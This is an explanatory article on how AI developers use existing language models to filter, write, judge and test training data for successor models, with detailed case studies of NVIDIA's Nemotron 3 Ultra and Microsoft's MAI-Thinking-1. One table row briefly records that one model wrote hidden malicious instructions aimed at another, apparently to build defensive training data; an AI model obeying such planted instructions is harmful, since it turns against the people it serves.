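# Using current AI models to train, curate data for and evaluate their successors

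## How training moved from one model to many

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). By choosing one token after another, it can produce an essay, a proof or a computer program. For some years, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trained each model mostly on text that people had written for other purposes, plus answers and ratings from paid workers. Developers now also use existing models, which may select the training text, write some of it, demonstrate solutions, set practice tasks, grade the attempts and test the new model.

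The successor model is the model being built, and a helper model is any existing model used in making it, whether from the same company or another. Synthetic data is training text or interaction records that come wholly or partly from a model.

### The stages and what each consumes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of raw text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the correct token a little more likely. Mid-training works the same way but uses a smaller, more carefully selected set of text, which is often synthetic.

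Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the responses in worked examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a good response. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses tasks and scores. The model attempts each task, a verifier scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The verifier can be a program, another model or a person. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, and an environment is a task packaged with its tools and scoring rule. SFT requires somebody who can produce a good answer, whereas RL only requires a way to recognise one, which is often much easier.

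How a score becomes a change in the model depends on the algorithm. One rule turns up constantly in recent work: Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for its DeepSeekMath model. The model makes several attempts at one task and each attempt gets a reward r. If m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

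A = (r − m) / s

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model tries a maths problem eight times under this scoring and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, and which tasks those are changes as training goes on.

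The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group average instead, as *DeepDiver* (2025) explains, so it doesn't need a critic, but it usually needs many more attempts per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by s also inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts come out the same. If only one answer in eight is right, for example, its advantage is +2.65. Dropping the division removes this bias but gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which may be what the model most needs to learn from.

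### The older pattern: GPT-3 and InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a clear example of the earlier practice. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). About 60 per cent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest from a more selective web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

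Even so, OpenAI used a second model in the process. Raw Common Crawl was of poor quality, so the company trained a small classifier to tell curated text from unfiltered web pages. The classifier used logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, on little more than counts of the words in each page. It gave every page a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI then selected pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept. With OpenAI's settings, a page scoring 0.9 had roughly a 42 per cent chance of being kept and a page scoring 0.5 had a chance of under 3 per cent. This step and the removal of near-duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

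GPT-3 was good at continuing text but bad at doing what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with the help of about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, which went with other training prompts into a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set of about 13,000. Then they ranked between four and nine model answers for each prompt in a set of 33,000. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter language model that outputs a single number. If the two answers in a pair score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's implied probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value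 between 0 and 1. Training raises that probability for the answer the contractor preferred. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using scores from the reward model.

Labellers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs for the large model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

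In what is sometimes called the era of human feedback, the judgments came from people, but training already relied on several models. The RL stage used four networks: the model in training, the reward model, a critic that started as a copy of the reward model, and the SFT model, which kept the new model from drifting too far as it was optimized for reward. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, and to pick the winner when two of them held a contest to find the best introductory prompt for plain GPT-3.

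A reward model predicted the preferred answer about 72 per cent of the time for labellers whose rankings had been used to train it, and about 70 per cent for labellers it had no data from. The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. These measurements aren't quite the same, but they suggest the model already agreed with labellers almost as often as another labeller would. In 2022 a small amount of human judgment was used to train a model that then produced a large number of scores. Current practice takes the same approach with less human judgment at the start.

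### The steps away from it, 2022 to 2025

Writing demonstrations was the first job that moved from people to models. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. The researchers showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six from the human set and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks. A filter removed instructions worded too similarly to ones already in the pool, along with obvious failures such as answers that repeated the input. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances.

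This was possible because a big enough pretrained model can pick up a pattern from a handful of examples in its prompt, as Brown and colleagues had reported two years earlier. The data was rough. When one of the researchers checked 200 instances, 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable, and only 54 per cent of the instances were right in every part. Yet training on it raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, measured by word overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9. The first version of InstructGPT scored 40.8.

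Plain GPT-3 scored so low because it rambled and didn't stop where it should. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format of an answer, which even half-wrong examples can teach. In the human ratings, improvement nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, but answers from a better model helped further. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, the model trained on the rewritten set did 10 per cent better.

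In the same month, models also began to take over the rankings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced contractors' labels for harmfulness with a model's own choices between answers, guided by a short list of written principles. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues noted that the reward in the older method already came from a model, so the new method automated one earlier step. Models had only just become good enough to do this. On an earlier set of 221 paired answers, they now picked the better one well over 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers had to write 217 harder pairs to get an informative test.

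Both ideas spread during 2023. Stanford's Alpaca combined Self-Instruct-style instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta used human text as the answers and had a model write instructions that might have led to them. The same model then selected the best pairs for training a stronger model.

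GPT-4 also appeared in 2023. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (everything after pretraining), Nathan Lambert says that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 were too unreliable to write or supervise training data, and that models became able to judge other models' answers with GPT-4. Price also drove the shift to using models. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's label costs less than a cent.

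The threshold is probably less sharp than that, since it depends on the job. Constitutional AI predates GPT-4. For Llama 3, built in 2024, Meta used Llama 2 to help make the classifiers that sorted the pretraining text, according to a Meta statement quoted in Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*. A model that is a poor judge of answers to difficult questions can still be quite good at telling a decent web page from a bad one, which is a far easier task. Errors on single pages also matter little among billions.

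The next step was reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their training relies heavily on RL with hard verification, which checks an answer by execution or exact comparison, such as running a program's tests or matching a known answer. Neither a person nor a judging model has to read the working. This training required an RL method that uses little compute, such as GRPO, and a starting model that could already succeed occasionally, because when every attempt in a group fails, there is no above-average attempt to learn from.

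Lambert's rough figures for well-known public datasets show the effect on training data. Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or around 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 per prompt. It is hard to imagine anyone paying people to write 1.2 million documents of that length.

RL also created demand for environments in which models can practise. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data, as saying that RL makes up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI has reasons to promote a new product line, so the figure is better evidence that RL's share is growing than of how large it is. Kantrowitz gives the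 example that to teach a model to navigate banking websites, trainers have to build almost every conceivable step in advance.

### Seven jobs for helper models

Helper models now fill at least seven roles. Most of them existed in some form in 2022, as the right-hand column shows.

| Role | What the helper model does | Who or what did it for GPT-3 and InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | Scores and selects training text | A word-count classifier, and researchers' choice of sources |
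| Writer | Produces or rewrites training text and prompts | Authors of web pages and books; customers and contractors for prompts |
| Teacher | Supplies answers or token probabilities for the successor to imitate | Contractors' demonstrations |
| Environment builder | Makes tasks, tools and scoring rules for practice | Hardly needed: one prompt, one response, one score |
| Judge | Scores attempts during training | Contractors' rankings, by way of the reward model |
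| Examiner | Tests the finished model | Contractors' ratings and public benchmarks |
| Engineer | Writes the code and runs the experiments | Researchers |

The newest role for AI models is engineering their successors. In March 2026 Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cited a TIME report that Anthropic's model Claude was writing some 70 to 90 per cent of the code used to develop the company's future models. But writing code is only part of the job. At that point OpenAI's best-performing model could solve just 8 per cent of a set of research and engineering problems that had held up work at the company.

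Since each released model can do any of these jobs, model-making has become a continuous process. InstructGPT was an early example. OpenAI's first contractors had to write instruction-like prompts themselves, because users of plain GPT-3 rarely typed any. Once customers could use an early InstructGPT, they typed many, and those prompts became the main source for training the later versions.

A better model can also be used to improve old data. Interconnects pointed out in mid-2024 that many public datasets still contained answers from an early GPT-4, which scored about 100 points below the latest version on a popular leaderboard based on human votes. Anyone could improve these datasets by having the newer model answer the same prompts. The same thing happened within a single project when Nvidia built its Nemotron-4 340B model in several rounds, using a reward model to discard weak dialogues.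 Nvidia reported that the newly trained model could surpass the one that had generated its data.

People are still involved, but how much varies by stage. Lambert thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human data for SFT. Academic studies often find that preference labels from models are about as good as those from people, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People still have to establish the right answers for benchmarks.

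## Which models helped to make one model: two documented cases

In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), names the helper models used to produce most of the new training data, often down to the exact version. The same month, Microsoft described MAI-Thinking-1, a model whose developers tried to keep other models' writing out of its training.

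### The inventory for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA pretrained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, then trained it with supervised fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. In parallel, it trained more than ten specialist versions of Ultra for jobs such as software engineering, web search and office work. In the last big stage, NVIDIA used the specialists as teachers to score Ultra's own text token by token.

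The table lists the main places where a model supplied or judged something. A dash means that NVIDIA gives no figure.

| Stage | Helper model | Job | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Qwen3-30B | Wrote factual questions from Wikipedia articles | – |
| Pretraining | Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | Summarised court cases; wrote and sorted legal questions | 5.4 million summaries, plus the questions |
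| Pretraining | Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | Wrote out the reasoning for questions about moral scenarios | – |
| SFT | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Wrote some of the terminal tasks and acted in all of them | About 370,000 conversations |
| SFT | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Solved maths problems, with and without tools | 3.7 million samples |
| SFT | GPT-OSS-120B | Solved competitive-programming problems | 3.5 million traces |
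| SFT | MiniMax 2.1, MiniMax 2.5, GLM 5.1 | Searched the web to answer hard questions | – |
| SFT | GPT-OSS-120B | Researched questions in an offline copy of part of the web | About 21,700 trajectories |
| SFT | MiniMax 2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Fixed bugs reported on GitHub | – |
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | Wrote programs for NVIDIA's chips, and specifications for chip designs | About 100,000 and 1.2 million samples |
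| SFT | GLM-5, with an NVIDIA reward model | Wrote chat answers; the reward model chose among them | – |
| SFT | DeepSeek-V3-0324, NVIDIA's Riva Translate | Translated training examples | About 90,000 from Riva, all on safety |
| Training the specialists | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Solved maths and science problems | 545,431 checked maths solutions, plus science |
| Training the specialists | An unnamed "strong model" | Carried out office tasks | – |
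| Training the specialists | Nemotron 3 Super and Nano | Super wrote hidden malicious instructions; Nano was the target | – |
| Testing | GPT-5.2 | Played the customer in service tests; graded financial answers | 200 financial questions |

Some models did several jobs within one dataset. The chat data began with prompts that real people had typed into public chatbots. GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. GLM-5 then also played the user, following strategies that people had written, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. In some conversations, NVIDIA deliberately left a weaker answer in an earlier turn. Ultra trained only on the final answer, so it could learn to recover from the weaker answer without learning to imitate it.

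The terminal data was produced in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented some of the tasks and attempted them in a live terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It read the result of each command before choosing the next.

Trajectories can contain bad habits even when the attempt succeeds. For the GitHub bugs, NVIDIA checked every trajectory against a fixed set of rules, which didn't require a model. It removed attempts in which the helper kept undoing its own edits, used commands that could fetch code from elsewhere, or changed the program without ever running a test.

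### Fourteen models from five developers

NVIDIA names 14 models from outside the company that it used for the training data alone, counting each version separately. Thirteen are from Chinese companies: five from DeepSeek, four from Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), and two each from MiniMax and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). The only American one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was among the most widely used, since it solved problems, wrote tasks and marked other models' solutions. The only closed model in the inventory is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI doesn't release for download, and it was used only in testing.

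NVIDIA's own models come on top of these. They include the translator, the reward models, the two earlier Nemotrons and all the specialists.

Fourteen is also a minimum, because Ultra inherited data from Super, the smaller model before it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model translated Super's training examples into languages such as German and French, and a small Qwen3 model repaired the formatting. Ultra reused those translations, so at least one more model contributed to it. Ultra's pretraining mix also builds on Super's, which included Python problems written by a smaller GPT-OSS model.

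NVIDIA credits one set of search trajectories to MiniMax 2.1 in the Ultra report, but credits what seems to be the same set to MiniMax-M2 in the earlier report. MiniMax-M2 may only be a looser name for the same model, but the discrepancy shows how hard it can be to trace a dataset after two rounds of reuse.

By October 2026, NVIDIA had in turn used Ultra to help train a newer model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the pretrained version of Ultra was the teacher for the new Super over 1 trillion tokens, and that the old Super was the teacher for the new Lightning. NVIDIA also added an outside model, Google's open Gemma 4, which translated English documents into Indian languages and graded its own translations. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model may favour its own work when grading it.

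### Where people and ordinary programs come in

It would be wrong to conclude from the table that models wrote Ultra from start to finish. Text from web crawls made up about 49 per cent of the tokens in the first 15 trillion and 38 per cent in the last 5 trillion. That category does include synthetic text, but NVIDIA generated the synthetic part from filtered web pages, so people's writing is underneath it. NVIDIA also added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, with a cut-off of September 2025, and the mix contains Wikipedia, academic papers and the text of laws and regulations. (Some of the newer web pages and code will have come from models too, and nobody knows how much.)

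Most of the helper models also started from material that people had made. Qwen3 wrote factual questions from statements in Wikipedia articles, and legal questions from contracts, court opinions and regulations. The programming problems came from contest sites such as Codeforces, and the bugs came from real software projects.

NVIDIA expanded 565 expert-written questions about companies' annual and quarterly filings into a finance dataset for Super with 366,243 question-and-answer pairs, or about 650 for each original question. A program swapped in other large American companies and other years, and GPT-OSS-120B reworded the resulting questions. GPT-OSS-120B then wrote five answers to each question, a large Qwen3 model selected the best one, and a smaller Qwen3 model discarded questions without a complete answer.

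NVIDIA still went to outside suppliers for some of the hardest material. Data vendors helped create search questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and AfterQuery supplied the office tasks. This suggests that, at least for now, models are worse at producing good, difficult tasks than good answers, although vendors can use models too, and NVIDIA doesn't describe how these suppliers produced their questions.

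Human involvement has fallen most in checking. NVIDIA tested its translated safety examples by having each one translated back into English and compared with the original. It dropped those with a similarity score below 0.8, which were about 10 to 15 per cent of the examples in each language. People looked only at some of the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, to see whether the filter was working.

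Ordinary programs checked the helper models' work where possible. When a helper wrote code for NVIDIA's chips, the company compiled it, compared its numerical output with the correct result and measured its speed. These tests were a better check than a model's opinion of the code would have been. The company kept the fastest version that worked.

### What the helpers did and didn't pass on

Ultra performed about as well as other large open models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs from GitHub, it scored 70.7 per cent, below all six open models that NVIDIA compared it with, which scored between 73.5 and 76.2. It did better on PinchBench, a coding-agent test that NVIDIA held back until the final model was ready, scoring 90.0, within 1.3 points of the best.

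The helpers gave Ultra much of its practice in solving problems, but it learned to avoid making up answers mostly through later training on its own attempts. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures, among other things, how reliably a model avoids making up an answer when it lacks the right answer. Ultra scored 4.8 out of 100 on this measure after SFT, which consisted largely of copying helpers. RL raised the score to 46.3. The two rounds of learning from specialists, one of which NVIDIA had trained to abstain when uncertain, raised it to 78.7, the highest score in the comparison.

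### MAI-Thinking-1, the model that was meant to learn for itself

Microsoft AI took the opposite approach. Its *MAI-Thinking-1*, also from June 2026, describes a model that uses 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token. The developers pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, then mid-trained it on 3.55 trillion tokens. They used no text from language models in pretraining, and tried to find and remove any in the pages they collected. They also avoided ready-made open datasets at this stage, and did not distil from any other company's model.

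Before RL, developers usually show a reasoning model examples of worked reasoning, often from an older model, so that some of its early attempts succeed. Microsoft AI writes that its model began RL "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". But its mid-training had put extra weight on science, maths and code, which presumably made early successes more likely.

Microsoft AI concedes that models acquire skills faster by imitation, but argues that skills learned this way are less robust and harder to steer, and so make a worse base for a long run of RL. That is plausible, since a model that has copied one style of reasoning might explore fewer alternatives. However, a proper test would require two models that differ only in their use of imitation, and MAI-Thinking-1 and Nemotron differ in almost every respect.

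Models still helped to make MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one for science and maths, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in a single model. It also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of an earlier version of itself, and says this helped keep RL going for thousands of steps. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, came from OpenAI. A promise not to imitate other models also does not rule out using them as filters or judges, because a model can reject a web page or score an answer without writing any training text.

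Smaller models had another job, which was to help the developers choose between designs and datasets. Microsoft AI trained a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters up to about 36 billion, and looked at how the prediction error L falls as the computing power C goes up. The company fits a curve of the form

L = A × C^(−α) + E

where A, α and E are constants estimated from the existing design. E is the error that would remain however much computing power went in. Suppose a new design reaches some error at a cost of C₁, and the curve implies that the existing design would need C₀ to get there. The efficiency gain is C₀ / C₁, and anything above 1 favours the new design. One alternative layout scored 0.73 when the developers measured cost in training time, which means the existing design would reach the same quality in 73 per cent of the time. They work with several sizes because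 an improvement that looks good in a small model often shrinks in a bigger one.

The resulting model was competitive. Microsoft AI reports that it scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, and 87.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems on which Ultra scored 89.0. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Microsoft's model scored 52.8 per cent. The October version of Nemotron Super scored 51.78, which NVIDIA says was higher than Ultra's score. Each company ran the tests itself under its own conditions, so differences of a point or two mean very little.

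A developer can therefore reach about this level without copying anyone else's model, though that doesn't mean it's worth the effort. MAI-Thinking-1 needed 50% more pretraining tokens than Ultra, and Microsoft could afford to build its whole corpus and training system in-house. A smaller developer may have no realistic alternative to borrowing from other developers' models.

### Why the frontier is harder to see

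Even a detailed inventory can't show how much each model contributed. The 5.4 million legal summaries might have improved Ultra less than the 370,000 terminal conversations did, or the reverse. To find out, NVIDIA would have to train Ultra again without one of them, which would be extremely expensive. The company did test a few of its synthetic datasets separately, but on smaller models.

The chain of models also goes back further than the inventory. Some of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 may have come from still older models. NVIDIA made the reward model for Super by training a Qwen3 model on human preferences. That reward model could have inherited traits from any models that helped to make Qwen3.

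OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less than NVIDIA about how they make their leading models, so outsiders know their methods only in outline. Inferring the missing details from Nemotron would be risky. NVIDIA used 14 outside models, presumably in part because they were better than its own at particular jobs. A company that already has one of the strongest models in the world has less reason to use outside models, and can use its own earlier or unreleased ones instead. These companies probably use models for much the same jobs as NVIDIA, but the models are likely to be different, and outsiders don't know how much they are used.

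## Selecting training text with models

Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training text, holds far more than anyone wants to train on. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started with 240 trillion tokens from it and kept 3.8 trillion, less than 2 per cent. It applied fixed rules and removed duplicates, then used a small model to discard nine-tenths of the remaining documents. Developers use models because rules can catch spam and broken pages but can't tell a clear explanation from a muddled one.

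### A large model labels, a small model reads

Usually a developer writes criteria for a good page and has a large model score a sample of pages against them. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict the scores, runs it over the whole corpus, and keeps the pages that score above a threshold.

The small classifier saves compute, because a model with N parameters performs about 2 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP) to read D tokens.

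| Job | Parameters | Tokens read | Cost in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model reads the whole corpus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Large model labels 460,000 pages of 1,000 tokens | 70 billion | 460 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Small classifier reads the whole corpus | 100 million | 15 trillion | 3 × 10²¹ |

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, while reading the same text takes about 2 × N × D. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to read the corpus would therefore take about three times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on it. Labelling the sample takes almost no compute, and having the large model read everything would take nearly 700 times as much as the two steps together.

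The sizes in the table roughly match those of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The model added up points criterion by criterion, which worked better than giving one overall grade. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour the abstracts of technical papers.

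For the small classifier, the team took an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and used 410,000 of the scores to fit a linear regression that predicts a page's score from those numbers. On the remaining 50,000 pages, the classifier picked out those that Llama had given 3 or more with an F1 score of 82 per cent. F1 combines the share of good pages found with the share of selected pages that are good. Scoring the full 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Scoring them with Llama would have taken about 4 million hours at the same rate per operation.

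Meta used Llama 2 to help sort the training text for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described the quality it wanted and had the chat version of Llama 2 decide which of a set of cleaned web pages met the description. Meta then trained a much smaller model, DistilRoberta, on those decisions and used it to score every document. It built classifiers for code and reasoning text in the same way, and ranked pages in other languages with a multilingual classifier based on Llama 2.

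### Three open datasets from 2024

FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33 to 37 per cent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between performance on tests like these and performance on tests of everyday common sense. The looser version, with a threshold of 2, contains 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

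DataComp-LM is a contest between methods of selecting training text. Entrants all use the same pool of documents, model design and training recipe, so differences in the results come from the data. Li and colleagues tried seven additions to a rule-based pipeline and scored the results on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The rules alone scored 27.5. Asking a language model directly whether each document was helpful raised the score to 28.6. The best addition was fastText, a simple classifier that works from words and pairs of neighbouring words, which raised it to 30.2. Selecting pages by how many other pages link to them lowered it to 26.1.

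The choice of good examples for the classifier mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the classifier had learned from Wikipedia pages, and 37.5 when it had learned from roughly the mix used for GPT-3. The score rose to 41.0 with a combination of popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. Models had written most of OpenHermes, so they helped to define good text here too, although they didn't grade any pages. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for finding good training text.

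In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA started from the fact that good classifiers disagree. They ran the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers over the same crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that either classifier marked as high quality, the two agreed on only 10 per cent.

Su and colleagues therefore combined three classifiers. They trained two on educational scores from Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B, and took the third from DataComp-LM. Each classifier sorted the documents into 20 equal bands, numbered 0 to 19, and each document got the highest of its three numbers. The combination marked 25 per cent of the text as high quality, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for single classifiers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 per cent over ten tests, against 58.0 to 59.0 for the single classifiers. The gap is small,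 so the main benefit was having two or three times as much text of about the same quality.

Next, to test each band, the team continued training a partly trained model with a third of the data coming from that band, then measured its performance on nine tasks. They used the results to merge the 20 bands into five quality tiers. All 4.4 trillion tokens of web text stayed in the dataset with a tier label, so developers could decide how often to use each tier.

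Su and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens on each of the main datasets, adding the same other sources each time. HellaSwag, in the table, is a benchmark in which a model chooses the likely continuation of an everyday scene.

| Dataset | Size (tokens) | Estimated unique web tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 42.4 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
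| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| DataComp-LM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 76.6 | 60.1 |

The two FineWeb-Edu rows have the same average because the stricter filter's gains on school science offset its loss of nearly five points on HellaSwag. Selection explains only part of the last row's lead, since almost half of that dataset is questions and answers that a model wrote from the best pages.

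### What a high score measures

It's tempting to think that these classifiers find text resembling the good examples. Mathematically, they do something slightly different. If p_good(x) is the probability of document x among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl, an ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Suppose one document has relative probabilities of 4 among the good examples and 1 on the web, and another has 10 in both. The first scores 0.8 and the second 0.5, although the second is more typical of the good examples. A document can therefore score highly mainly because it is unlike ordinary web text.

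Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the effects of filtering on models of 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally improved answers to the easier ARC questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the good examples. For two of the sets of good examples, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted those examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mostly by removing noise, and that the score reflects style and subject more than quality. Most of their tests used small models and one benchmark, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain.

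More direct evidence about style comes from *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), in which a Qwen model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6 per cent of the documents went from a score of 2 or less to passing the threshold of 3.

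Some of this comes from the large model's labels. On average, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 documents 0.77 points higher for educational value than human annotators did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. The higher scores may also be partly deserved, since a tidier page may be easier to learn from. Su and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia-style rewrites of poor pages gave better models on average than training on the originals.

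A filter for educational value also changes the mix of subjects in the training text. Penedo and colleagues found that their filter increased the share of pages about teaching, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on the filtered text was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and a collection of tweets in African American English. The tweets are both informal and in a dialect, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but either way the model starts out with a weaker grasp of the way many people write.

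Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaperon* that much of FineWeb-Edu's success comes from favoring domains that match popular benchmarks. To try to avoid this, they filtered the training text for their own French and English models by accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. Another language model judged these models' writing to be more fluent and coherent, but the models scored below comparable ones on benchmarks. When the researchers continued training on a mix that included the test questions, the scores became competitive, but the writing got somewhat worse.

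Some researchers now openly select training text to improve benchmark scores. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method called BETR, which ranks documents by their similarity to examples of the target tasks and trains a small classifier on the ranking. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared four classifiers, and one based on BETR gave the best average accuracy, a little over 0.53, against 0.51 for one trained on Llama's scores. Those scores were also aimed at benchmarks, since Llama was instructed to judge whether a document would help a model answer "benchmark-style questions". Selecting data this way is sensible if the benchmarks represent what users need, but it makes the same benchmarks weaker evidence that the model is good at anything else.

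Worse, filters may let test questions into the training data. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7 per cent of MMLU entries appear in the DataComp-LM dataset. Still, leakage doesn't seem to explain the gains from filtering. When Li and colleagues retrained without the overlaps they could find, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the FineWeb-Edu text matching MMLU and two other tests consisted of shared background passages, without the answers.

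### How much to keep, and of what

A filter that keeps a tenth of the web can leave a developer short of text. Su and colleagues estimate that the DataComp-LM dataset has only about 1 trillion unique tokens, because many of its documents are near-copies. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat them about 15 times, and they cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

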